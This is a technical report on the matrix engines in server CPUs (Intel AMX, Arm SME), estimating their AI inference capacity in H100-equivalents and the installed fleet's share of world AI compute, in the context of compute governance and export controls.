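# Server CPUs with matrix engines as AI compute outside chip controls

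## Matrix engines in CPUs and the idea of governing AI through chips

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system and programs. Since 2023, Intel has built a matrix engine into many of its server CPUs, a hardware unit that multiplies blocks of numbers in one instruction. Most of an AI model's work is this kind of multiplication, which companies normally do on specialised AI chips, mainly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs. Governments have begun to treat control over those AI chips as a way to influence AI. The United States restricts their export, and the wider idea of regulating AI through the chips and computing power it needs is called compute governance. Discussions of compute governance have paid little attention to server CPUs, although data centres everywhere run on them. Whether that matters depends on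 how much AI work these CPUs could do and what the chip rules cover.

### Why AI models are mostly matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply a matrix of M rows and K columns by another of K rows and N columns, a computer takes each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the products. Each of the M × N results takes K multiply-adds, so the full multiplication takes M × N × K. By convention, one multiply-add counts as two operations.

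A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and represents each one as a long row of numbers. It transforms these rows by multiplying them by matrices of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Most modern language models stack many Transformer blocks. *SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026), a study of language models on Arm CPUs, divides the block into two parts. Attention relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network then processes each token further. Both parts consist of large matrix multiplications with lighter steps in between, such as the softmax function, which turns raw scores into proportions.

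Developers need this arithmetic for both training and inference. Training sets the model's weights by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights after each batch. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. A single training run of a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas one copy of the finished model can answer requests on a few chips.

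### What AMX does in one instruction

CPUs have long had vector units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Intel's AVX-512 uses 512-bit registers (small stores inside the core), each of which holds 64 numbers in INT8, an 8-bit integer format, or 32 in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. BF16 covers the same range as the standard 32-bit format, FP32, but with fewer digits of precision. Intel (2022) recommends INT8 for inference that can do without full precision and BF16 for most training.

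Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) work on blocks of data instead of single rows. Each core has eight tile registers, each holding up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, and a unit that multiplies tiles. A program first sets the shape of the tiles. It then loads a small block from each of the two big matrices, multiplies them, repeats this with the next pair of blocks, and writes the finished tile back to memory. WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations* lists twelve instructions for these operations in the first version.

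The INT8 multiply instruction multiplies a 16 × 64 tile of numbers by a 64 × 16 tile and adds the product to a 16 × 16 tile of running totals. This takes 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 multiply-adds. *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (2026), a paper on high-precision arithmetic with such units, gives the same figure. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, for a total of 32,768. At Intel's stated peak of 2,048 INT8 operations per core per cycle, one tile multiplication keeps the unit busy for 16 cycles.

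A core of the previous Xeon generation reached 256 INT8 operations per cycle with AVX-512, an eighth of the AMX rate. In BF16, the AMX peak is 1,024 operations per cycle. Intel advertises this as a sixteenfold gain, but it is comparing BF16 with 64 operations per cycle in FP32, whose numbers are twice as long. At equal bit length, the gain is again about eightfold. These peak rates assume that the unit never waits for data. In Intel's own tests, a 56-core Xeon with AMX ran inference on six models 5.7 to 10 times faster than its 40-core predecessor, and part of that gain came from the extra cores and the switch to shorter numbers.

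XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) estimates that the AMX unit takes up 12 percent of the combined area of a CPU core and its nearest caches. Chip makers give up this space because sending work to a separate AI chip also has drawbacks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points to the delay in moving data between chips, which users notice when they wait for an answer, and the extra difficulty of writing code for two kinds of processor.

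### Arm's version

Arm, which licenses CPU designs and instruction sets to other companies, has an equivalent called the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). SME computes outer products, which means it multiplies every number in one row by every number in another and adds the resulting grid to a matrix register. Two rows of 16 numbers yield 256 products, where a vector unit would get 16 from the same two loads. Arm presents this ratio of multiplications to loads as the purpose of the design. To multiply two full matrices, the program steps through the columns of one and the rows of the other, adding each grid to the running total.

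Arm lets chip designers choose the size and number of SME units, so SME hardware varies widely from chip to chip. Zheng, Huang and colleagues wrote attention code for two SME chips in *SMEAtten*. They had to divide the work differently on each because cores on Apple's M4 share an SME engine, while each core of the LX2, a 304-core server processor, has its own. The LX2's SME unit has a peak rate about four times that of the core's vector units, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026).

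### Prefill, decode and the memory limit

A matrix engine only helps when data reaches it fast enough, which in language models depends on the phase. The model processes all the prompt's tokens at once in prefill, then generates the answer in decode, usually one token at a time. With a 1,000-token prompt, prefill can read each weight from memory once and use it 1,000 times. Decode for a single user has to read the weights again for every new token and uses each of them once per read.

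Chen and Chen put this into a formula:

attainable rate = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the peak rate of the arithmetic units, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves. In their measurements with FP16, another 16-bit format, eight ordinary cores reached 1.85 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), two SME workers reached 2.92, and all of them together reached 4.27. The cores alone read 247 gigabytes per second from memory and SME alone read 224, but using both brought no increase.

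In single-user decode, each 16-bit weight takes two bytes and is used in one multiply-add (two operations) per token, so the chip performs about one operation per byte read. Memory bandwidth of 247 gigabytes per second therefore limits decode to about 0.25 TFLOPS, a small fraction of what the ordinary cores could do without a matrix engine. The engine is most useful in prefill and training, which process many tokens together, and helps to some extent when a server decodes answers for many users in one batch.

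### Which server CPUs have a matrix engine

The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Server CPU | Matrix engine | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon with performance cores (4th and 5th generation, Xeon 6) | Yes, AMX | INT8 and BF16; Xeon 6 adds FP16 |
| Intel Xeon 6 and 6+ with efficiency cores | No | AVX2 vector units |
| AMD EPYC, including the 2026 "Venice" series | No | AVX-512 vector units |
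| AWS Graviton4 | No | Arm Neoverse V2 cores, vector units |
| AWS Graviton5, Microsoft Cobalt 200 | Probably not | Arm Neoverse V3 cores |
| Nvidia Grace and Vera | Apparently not | Four and six 128-bit vector units per core |
| Huawei Kunpeng 920, newer versions | Yes, SME | |
| LX2 | Yes, SME | One unit per core |
| IBM Power | Yes | Cores share the hardware |

In the Intel rows, the Xeon name alone does not show whether a chip has AMX. Performance-core Xeon 6 chips have up to 128 cores and all include AMX, while efficiency-core versions have up to 288 cores and none include it. Intel's newest efficiency-core chip, the 288-core Xeon 6+, came out in June 2026 with AVX2 only. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ Computex roundtable interview transcript* (2026) describes this as a deliberate decision. Counting all Xeons or Xeon cores therefore overstates how much AMX is in service.

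AMD sells no CPU with a matrix engine. Wccftech's *AMD Zen 6 CPU Core ISA Revealed* lists the new instructions in the Zen 6 core used in Venice. They extend the vector units to FP16 and more INT8 operations but don't add tiles. According to HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions*, AMD's first matrix unit will probably arrive with the core design after Zen 6, perhaps in 2028.

Arm's terminology is misleading because a CPU can have matrix-multiply instructions without having a matrix engine. Arm's list of architecture versions shows that it added these instructions to its ordinary vector units in Armv8.6-A, before it introduced SME in Armv9.2-A. Arm (2024) advertises them for Graviton4 as "Int8 MatMul". Each instruction performs 32 multiply-adds on 128-bit vectors, against 16,384 for an AMX tile multiplication. The difference in speed is much smaller than those figures suggest, because a core can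 issue the Arm instruction much more often.

There is little direct evidence on whether the newest Arm chips have matrix engines. TechInsights' *Arm Neoverse V3 Heads to the Clouds in AWS Graviton5* (2026) identifies the cores in Graviton5 and Cobalt 200 without mentioning SME. ServeTheHome's comparison of Grace and Vera likewise lists only vector units, to which Vera adds support for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. A vendor would be unlikely to leave a matrix engine out of its publicity, so the better guess is that these chips don't have one.

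SME seems to be uncommon in servers, even though many cloud companies now design Arm CPUs. It is mainly found in Apple's M4 family and recent phone chips, including MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Chen and Chen name one server line with it, the newer Kunpeng 920. The large known deployment is LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on brain simulation, reports that LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each, or some 45,000 processors. In ordinary data centres outside China, a matrix engine in a server CPU is nearly always AMX.

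### The case for governing AI through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) starts from the inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. A chip is a physical object whose full capacity only one person can use at a time. Developers also found that larger training runs reliably gave better models, so the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023.

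Four properties make compute practical to regulate. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts and needs an industrial building with matching power and cooling. It is excludable, because a chip's owner can refuse access to it. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines TSMC relied on. A newcomer would need many years and billions of dollars to replace any of these firms.

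Policymakers have built or proposed three main tools on this basis. The first is export control. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and widened the rules in 2023. The rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

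A training-compute threshold regulates developers instead of chips, imposing duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10^25. Chip tracking, the remaining tool, would record where AI chips are and who holds them, through a registry or functions in the chips.

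All of this suits large training runs on specialised hardware, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it suits anything else much less well. They expect compute governance to be less effective against small deployments, because a single copy of a trained model needs few chips and is hard to find. They also advise regulators to leave small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute alone, chiefly to protect privacy, and they reserve the term "AI chips" for high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI. A server CPU with a matrix engine fits badly into that division. It can do AI arithmetic, but its owner probably bought it to run databases or websites, and it sits in a general-purpose data centre. They note that satellite images cannot show what such a data centre is used for. They add that detectability might weaken if developers learned to spread training across many data centres or to use lower-quality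 compute, a qualification that bears directly on CPUs.

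## How much AI work one server CPU can do

Describing how much AI work a CPU can do takes three measures, because different jobs run into different limits. Peak arithmetic is the number of operations per second that the chip would perform if its matrix engines never waited for data. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that it can read from main memory. Useful output is the number of tokens per second that an actual model produces on it. Anyone can work out the first two from a specification sheet, but measuring useful output requires running the model.

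Dividing each measure of the CPU by the same measure of an Nvidia H100 expresses it in H100-equivalents. The common data-centre version of the H100 peaks at 989 TFLOPS in BF16 on dense matrices, reads 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory and holds 80 gigabytes. Nvidia also advertises a TFLOPS figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern.

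### Peak arithmetic

Peak arithmetic is a simple product, which CSET also uses to estimate CPU performance:

peak = cores × operations per core per cycle × clock speed

An AMX core performs up to 2,048 INT8 operations per cycle. For a 32-core Xeon running at 2.5 GHz, this gives:

32 × 2,048 × 2.5 billion = 164 trillion operations per second

The same chip therefore has a peak of 164 TOPS in INT8 and half that, 82 TFLOPS, in BF16. The BF16 figure is about a twelfth of an H100's, or 0.083 H100-equivalents. The ratio is the same in INT8 because the H100 also doubles its speed with 8-bit numbers.

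Processors with more cores have higher throughput. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives 784 INT8 TOPS for Granite Rapids, Intel's code name for the performance-core Xeon 6. That figure is consistent with 128 cores running at about 3 GHz and equals 0.40 H100-equivalents.

The clock speed is the least certain term. AMX instructions draw more power than most code, so a processor that runs them on every core may have to slow down to stay within its power limit. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo ThinkSystem SR650 V4 with Intel Xeon 6* (2025) lists a base clock of 2.0 GHz and an all-core turbo of 3.2 GHz for the 86-core Xeon 6787P. The processor's BF16 peak is 176 TFLOPS at the lower speed and 282 TFLOPS at the higher. Sustained AMX work probably runs between the two speeds. The choice of clock speed can also affect a chip's status under export rules.

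### Memory bandwidth

A server CPU reads its memory through several parallel channels, each moving eight bytes per transfer. DDR5-4800, the memory used in the first Xeons with AMX, makes 4.8 billion transfers per second on each channel. Eight channels therefore provide 8 × 8 × 4.8 = 307 gigabytes per second, about an eleventh of an H100's memory bandwidth.

Intel has since raised the limit to twelve memory channels at 8.8 billion transfers per second each, or 845 gigabytes per second in total, on its largest Xeon 6 chips. A few CPUs exceed this by using the stacked high-bandwidth memory found in GPUs. Microsoft's HBv5 cloud servers reach up to 7 terabytes per second this way, but their AMD processors have no matrix engine.

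| Processor (one socket) | Peak BF16 | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cores at 2.5 GHz, 8 channels of DDR5-4800 | 82 TFLOPS | 0.083 | 307 GB/s | 0.092 |
| 86 cores at 2.0 GHz, 8 channels of DDR5-6400 | 176 TFLOPS | 0.18 | 410 GB/s | 0.12 |
| The same 86 cores at 3.2 GHz | 282 TFLOPS | 0.28 | 410 GB/s | 0.12 |
| 128 cores at about 3 GHz, 12 channels at 8,800 | 392 TFLOPS | 0.40 | 845 GB/s | 0.25 |

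A socket is the place on a circuit board that holds one processor, and most servers have two. The conversions by arithmetic speed and by memory bandwidth nearly agree for the 32-core chip but differ more for the larger ones, because Intel has added cores faster than memory bandwidth. Counting the larger Xeons by arithmetic speed alone therefore overstates how much work they can do when memory bandwidth is the limit.

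### The decode ceiling

Single-user decode is such a job, because the processor reads the weights again for every new token. Only the active weights count, meaning those that the model uses for that token. This puts a ceiling on the processor's speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active weights × bytes per weight)

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up 8 gigabytes. The 32-core example can read 8 gigabytes 38 times a second, so it can produce at most 38 tokens per second for a single user. An H100 could reach about 420. With 16-bit weights, both limits fall by half.

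Many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the feed-forward part of each block into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Red Hat, a software company, ran one such model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, in the 2026 round of the industry benchmark MLPerf. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the processor reads 22 gigabytes per token, which limits it to 14 tokens per second. With a model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token, the limit would be 1.3 tokens per second. People read about five words per second, so even a mid-range Xeon could in principle generate text from a very large model faster than one person reads it.

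The matrix engine hardly helps with decode, since the 32-core chip can perform 534 INT8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and decode needs only two. CPUs could do more operations per byte than decode needs even before AMX. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives a figure of about 20 for a typical CPU, which is still far more than decode can use.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) tested Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 60-core Xeon 8580 processors with AMX switched on and off. AMX improved performance by only 1 to 4 percent in BF16 with small batches. Cores beyond the first 32 also added little.

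Developers can raise the ceiling by reading fewer bytes per token. They can use shorter numbers, or set many weights to zero and skip them. *SparAMX* (AbouElhamayed, Dotzel and colleagues, 2025) cut the time per token by a factor of 1.42 by skipping zeroed weights. In another method, speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass over its weights.

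### What processors reach in practice

Prefill and training depend more on arithmetic, and software has often left most of the hardware's arithmetic capacity unused. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie et al., 2025) tested a 36-core Xeon 8452Y with a BF16 peak of 73.7 TFLOPS. The test ran the expert layers of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and gave each expert up to 1,024 tokens at a time, a batch size that suits a matrix engine. The standard AI framework PyTorch, using Intel's AMX code, reached 5.4 TFLOPS, or 7 percent of the peak.

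Chen and colleagues mainly blamed PyTorch's layout of the weights in memory. They rearranged the weights to fit the AMX tiles and the processor's caches. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) gives 21.3 TFLOPS for the improved code, about 29 percent of the peak.

A test of plain matrix multiplication points to a similar limit. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (Cui and Liu, 2026) reports results from Intel's maths library on a server with two 32-core Xeons. BF16 on the matrix engines ran 3.7 to 5.1 times as fast as FP32 on the vector units, although its peak rate is 16 times as high. Because the FP32 code cannot have exceeded its own peak, the matrix engines reached at most about a third of theirs, assuming both ran at the same clock speed.

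Some papers quote theoretical peaks and others quote measured throughput, so their figures are not directly comparable. *CoX-MoE* (2026) gives a theoretical peak of 144 TFLOPS per socket for a fourth-generation Xeon. *DualPace* (2026) cites measured throughput of 20 TFLOPS for the same generation and 40 TFLOPS for Xeon 6.

In MLPerf's 2025 round, companies ran the same task on server CPUs and GPUs, which allows a comparison of useful output. The task was to summarise news articles with Llama 3.1 8B, using inputs of about 870 tokens and outputs of up to 128. Lenovo Press figures imply that a server with two 86-core Xeon 6787P processors reached about 777 tokens per second when it could process the articles in any order. Red Hat reported 5,777 tokens per second for one H100 using FP8. Each Xeon therefore had about a fifteenth (0.067) of the H100's throughput.

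This is well below both conversions in the table, which put the same processor at 0.12 H100s by bandwidth and at least 0.18 by arithmetic. The number format may explain part of the gap. Lenovo Press doesn't say which format its run used, and a Xeon's peak speed in BF16 is half that in INT8.

By a rough calculation, each chip used less than half of its peak speed. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, so one article takes about 16 trillion. At the measured speeds, each Xeon performed about 48 trillion useful operations per second and the H100 about 720 trillion. The Xeon therefore reached 27 percent of its BF16 peak at base clock, or 14 percent of its INT8 peak, and the H100 reached 36 percent of its FP8 peak.

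Both conversions are therefore better read as upper bounds on useful output. On a workload like this one, the 86-core Xeon delivered a little over half the output implied by its bandwidth, and between a quarter and two-fifths of that implied by its arithmetic. These fractions will vary with the model and the quality of the software.

### Large, cheap memory

CPUs do better than the ratios suggest when a model is too big for a GPU's memory. Lenovo's test server had 1,024 gigabytes of memory, or 512 per processor, which is more than six H100s have together. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B at 8 bits would fit easily into one processor's share, while its weights alone would nearly fill three H100s. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* describes models with a trillion parameters, whose weights take up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. AMD spreads them over four GPUs with 288 gigabytes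 each, but a two-socket server can hold them in ordinary memory.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this kind of memory because they take up a lot of it but read only a small part for each token. According to noze's *KTransformers*, 654 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters are in its 256 routed experts, and the model picks eight of these per token. About 20 billion expert parameters are therefore active for each token. Engineers can keep the experts in CPU memory and run the attention layers on one inexpensive GPU.

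*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* reports 21.5 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on a two-socket server with consumer GPUs. At that speed, the processors must read about 440 gigabytes of expert weights per second from CPU memory. The decode code uses AVX-512 vector units, so a server CPU without a matrix engine could do this job about as well if it had the same memory bandwidth.

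Some operators run models without a GPU. Intel engineers writing for LMSYS (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1, which is as large as DeepSeek-V3, on a single Xeon 6 server. They note that the model normally needs 8 or even 16 high-end accelerators because of its memory requirements. Their code for the mixture-of-experts layers used 85 percent of the available memory bandwidth, so well-written decode software can get much closer to the bandwidth limit than AMX code usually gets to peak arithmetic speed.

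### Batches and energy

The decode ceiling applies to one user at a time. A server can read each weight once and use it for a whole batch of users, so total output rises with batch size until arithmetic becomes the limit. Based on peak figures, that happens at about 270 users for the 32-core Xeon and 295 for an H100, which would make the two about equally good at batching.

In practice the CPU reaches its arithmetic limit with fewer users, at about 80 if it achieves only 29 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. Besides the weights, it has to read a separate cache of earlier tokens for each user. In tests by Chrapek and colleagues, INT8 throughput stopped rising at a batch size of about 64, while BF16 throughput levelled off near 512.

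Limits on response time make large batches even harder to use. In MLPerf's server test, which requires answers within set time limits, the two Xeons' combined throughput fell 64 percent, from 777 to 276 tokens per second, while the H100's fell 12 percent, to 5,103. Each Xeon then had less than 3 percent of the H100's throughput.

The same pattern affects which chip is cheaper to rent. Chrapek and colleagues compared cloud prices for running Llama 2 7B with the hardware's confidential-computing protections on. For small batches, the H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the Xeon. The Xeon's advantage shrank with longer prompts, and it also disappeared by a batch size of 128. CPUs are therefore most competitive for small models with few simultaneous users.

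Energy use per token follows the same pattern, because a busy processor produces more tokens for the power it draws. Lenovo Press (2026) measured Llama 3.1 8B in BF16 on several Xeon 6 processors. With 128 simultaneous users, the 96-core version produced about 8 million tokens per kilowatt-hour (0.45 joules per token) and the 32-core version about 4 million (0.9 joules per token).

Judging by rated power and the MLPerf results, running this model on Xeons would take roughly seven times as much electricity as running it on an H100. Intel rates the Xeon 6787P at 350 watts, so a pair draws 700 watts, the same as the H100 power limit listed in *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3 (8x)*. The two Xeons produced 777 tokens per second and the H100 produced 5,777, or about 0.9 and 0.12 joules per token. The estimate leaves out the rest of each server, including the host CPU that every H100 needs.

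## How much AI compute the installed server CPUs represent

About 30 million Intel server CPUs with AMX are probably in service at the end of 2026. At peak speed they could do as much arithmetic as 2.5 million H100s, or about 6 percent of what the world's dedicated AI chips can do. There seems to be no published count of these processors, so the estimate multiplies four inputs:

capacity = x86 server CPUs sold since 2023 × Intel's share × share of Intel's chips with AMX × H100-equivalents per chip

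Market researchers publish quarterly sales of server CPUs that use x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors, but not how many of Intel's chips have AMX or how many cores the average one has. Depending on the assumptions about those two numbers, the total AI compute could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.9 million H100-equivalents.

### Counting sales since 2023

Intel and AMD together sold 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7.83 million in the second quarter and 6.59 million a year earlier, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially* (2026).

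Sales in the other quarters can be estimated from growth rates. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Second-quarter client CPU shipments increased 9.4% from last quarter*, server CPU sales in the second quarter of 2026 were 8 percent higher than in the previous quarter and 22 percent higher than a year earlier. That implies sales of about 7.25 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.4 million in the second quarter of 2025. Peddie (2025), in *Second-quarter client CPU shipments increased 8% from last quarter*, found almost no growth between the first two quarters of 2025, and Wccftech's *Global Client CPU Shipments Were Up 2.7% In Q4 2025* reports growth of 6.5 percent in the fourth quarter. Sales for all of 2025 therefore come to about 26.4 million.

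*First-quarter client CPU shipments decreased 14% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2025) reports that server CPU sales in the first quarter of 2025 were 26 percent higher than a year earlier. The same method gives about 22 million for 2024, if sales in the one missing quarter were between those of the quarters before and after it. The figure of 20 million for 2023 assumes that CPUs sold at the same rate as in early 2024. The 2026 figure of about 31 million assumes that fourth-quarter sales equal those of the third quarter.

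Intel's share of these sales has been falling. HotHardware's *AMD Data Center Server Market Share Hits New High* reports that AMD had 24.1 percent of units in the second quarter of 2024, which left Intel with 75.9 percent. Intel's share had fallen to 71.2 percent by the end of 2025, according to HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD had reached 35.5 percent by the third quarter of 2026. These shares come from Mercury Research, which tracks CPU sales, and Jon Peddie Research's figures for the same quarter are within two percentage points.

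### Which of Intel's chips have AMX

Intel's unit sales include many small processors for network and storage equipment, most of which lack AMX. The main server line, which Mercury calls Xeon SP, is the one that can have AMX. Mercury also calculates AMD's share against that line alone, so the line's size can be derived.

Xeon SP chips made up an estimated 61 percent of Intel's server CPU sales in the second quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises* reports that AMD had 34.5 percent of all x86 server CPUs that quarter, but 46.4 percent when Mercury counted only Xeon SP and AMD's EPYC. Out of every 100 processors sold, AMD therefore made 34.5 and Intel 65.5. For AMD's 34.5 to be 46.4 percent of the narrower group, about 40 of Intel's 65.5 must be Xeon SP chips. The same calculation with the figures in GIXtools' *Survey* gives 67 percent for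 the first quarter of 2025. Both results assume that nearly all of AMD's server chips are EPYCs.

Not every Xeon SP has AMX either. Intel kept selling earlier generations after it launched the first AMX chips in 2023, and its efficiency-core Xeons have never had AMX. The share with AMX must have risen as older models sold out. *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, describes Intel's 2026 sales as relying on Emerald Rapids (the fifth-generation Xeon) and Granite Rapids. Both have AMX. The yearly percentages in the AMX column below are assumptions, because Intel doesn't publish sales by generation.

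| Year | x86 server CPUs sold | Intel's share | Xeon SP share of Intel's units | Share of Xeon SP with AMX (low / central / high) | CPUs with AMX, central case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 million (assumed) | 78% (assumed) | 67% (assumed) | 15 / 25 / 35% | 2.6 million |
| 2024 | 22 million | 75% | 67% (assumed) | 45 / 60 / 75% | 6.7 million |
| 2025 | 26 million | 72% | 65% | 65 / 80 / 90% | 9.9 million |
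| 2026 | 31 million | 66% | 61% | 70 / 85 / 95% | 10.7 million |

The total is 30 million processors in the central case, 23 million in the low case and 35 million in the high case. Errors in the 2023 row matter little because few of that year's chips had AMX.

### How many are still in service

Servers seem to last five or six years, so almost all AMX chips should still be running. *Data Center Business Strategy*, a presentation by Kechichian, the head of Intel's data centre business, puts the worldwide x86 installed base at 63 million units in 2025. If each unit is a server with two processors, that makes 126 million CPUs.

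Servers have about two processors each on average. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Market Share*, counted 2.94 million servers shipped in the second quarter of 2025, when Intel and AMD sold about 6.4 million server CPUs. Fierce Sensors quotes an Intel speaker referring to "130 million Xeon-powered data centers", but that number makes sense only if he meant processors.

At 20 to 26 million sales a year, an installed base of 126 million takes five or six years to build up. Some owners evidently keep servers longer than that, since Kechichian also promotes Intel's newest efficiency-core chips as replacements for second-generation Xeons, which date from 2019. AMX chips make up a little under a quarter of the x86 processors in service, and the oldest are not yet four years old.

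The estimate leaves out Arm chips with SME, which would add little. According to ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026), TrendForce forecasts that Intel will have about 50 percent of the server CPU market in 2026, AMD 27, Nvidia 12, Amazon's cloud division AWS 4, Google 3, and all other makers combined, including Huawei, 4. If the 31 million x86 chips are 77 percent of the market, the whole market is about 41 million chips, and the other makers sell about 1.6 million. If half of those had SME and each matched a 32-core Xeon, one year's sales would add less than 0.07 million H100-equivalents.

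### Core counts and the range of the estimate

The average number of cores per chip is the least certain input, because Intel's models range from a handful of cores to 128 and sales by model are not public.

The price gap between AMD's and Intel's server CPUs is weak evidence that Intel's main server chips are small. In early 2026 AMD sold roughly a third of x86 server CPUs but took 46.2 percent of the revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*, which attributes the gap partly to the popularity of AMD's high-core-count models. AMD's average price was therefore about 1.7 times Intel's, but Intel's average includes the cheap network and storage chips. If those had brought in no revenue, the average Xeon SP would have cost nearly as much as the average EPYC.

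The central case uses an average of 32 cores per chip. The total depends more on this mean than on the core count of a typical chip, and a few very large processors can raise the mean considerably. For example, if nine chips in ten had 24 cores and the tenth had 128, the mean would be about 34.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs with AMX in service | 23 million | 30 million | 35 million |
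| Average cores and clock speed | 24 at 2.2 GHz | 32 at 2.5 GHz | 48 at 2.8 GHz |
| H100-equivalents per CPU, by arithmetic | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.139 |
| Memory (eight channels) | DDR5-4400 | DDR5-4800 | DDR5-6400 |
| H100-equivalents per CPU, by bandwidth | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.122 |
| **Fleet total, by arithmetic** | **1.3 million** | **2.5 million** | **4.9 million** |
| **Fleet total, by bandwidth** | **1.9 million** | **2.8 million** | **4.3 million** |

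These results scale with the assumed number of processors. Every 10 million 32-core processors add about 0.83 million H100-equivalents measured by arithmetic throughput, or 0.92 million by memory bandwidth.

Core count contributes most to the range in the arithmetic total because it doubles between the low and high cases, while the number of processors rises by a factor of 1.5 and the clock speed by 1.3. In the bandwidth total, the number of processors and the speed of their memory contribute about equally. The low and high cases assume that every input errs in the same direction, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle than at either end.

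The bandwidth total leaves out most of the server CPUs that could do single-user decode. This work hardly uses the matrix engine, so older Xeons and AMD's EPYCs can do it too. If the roughly 130 million x86 processors in service average 200 gigabytes per second, they would have the memory bandwidth of nearly 8 million H100s. For prefill, large batches and training, the arithmetic total is the better guide.

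### Compared with the world's AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates the stock of dedicated AI chips in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on peak dense 8-bit operations, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rate as 1,979 trillion per second. The arithmetic figures for Xeons use the same ratio, so the two totals are directly comparable.

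Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's AI chip stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Multiplying the two gives roughly 39 million for late 2026. On that basis, the AMX fleet's peak arithmetic is 6 percent of the AI chip stock in the central case, 3 percent in the low case and 13 percent in the high case. The AI chip figure is also uncertain, because most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two and its count covers only the five largest designers.

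The CPU share is shrinking. The central estimate for the end of 2025 was 19 million AMX processors, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about 11 percent of the AI chip stock. The AMX fleet grew by about half in 2026, while the AI chip stock more than doubled. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, which is only slightly less than the total for four years of AMX Xeons.

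If they all ran at peak speed, the world's AMX processors would still match the computing capacity that one leading AI developer had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the capacity available to Google DeepMind at that time at between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

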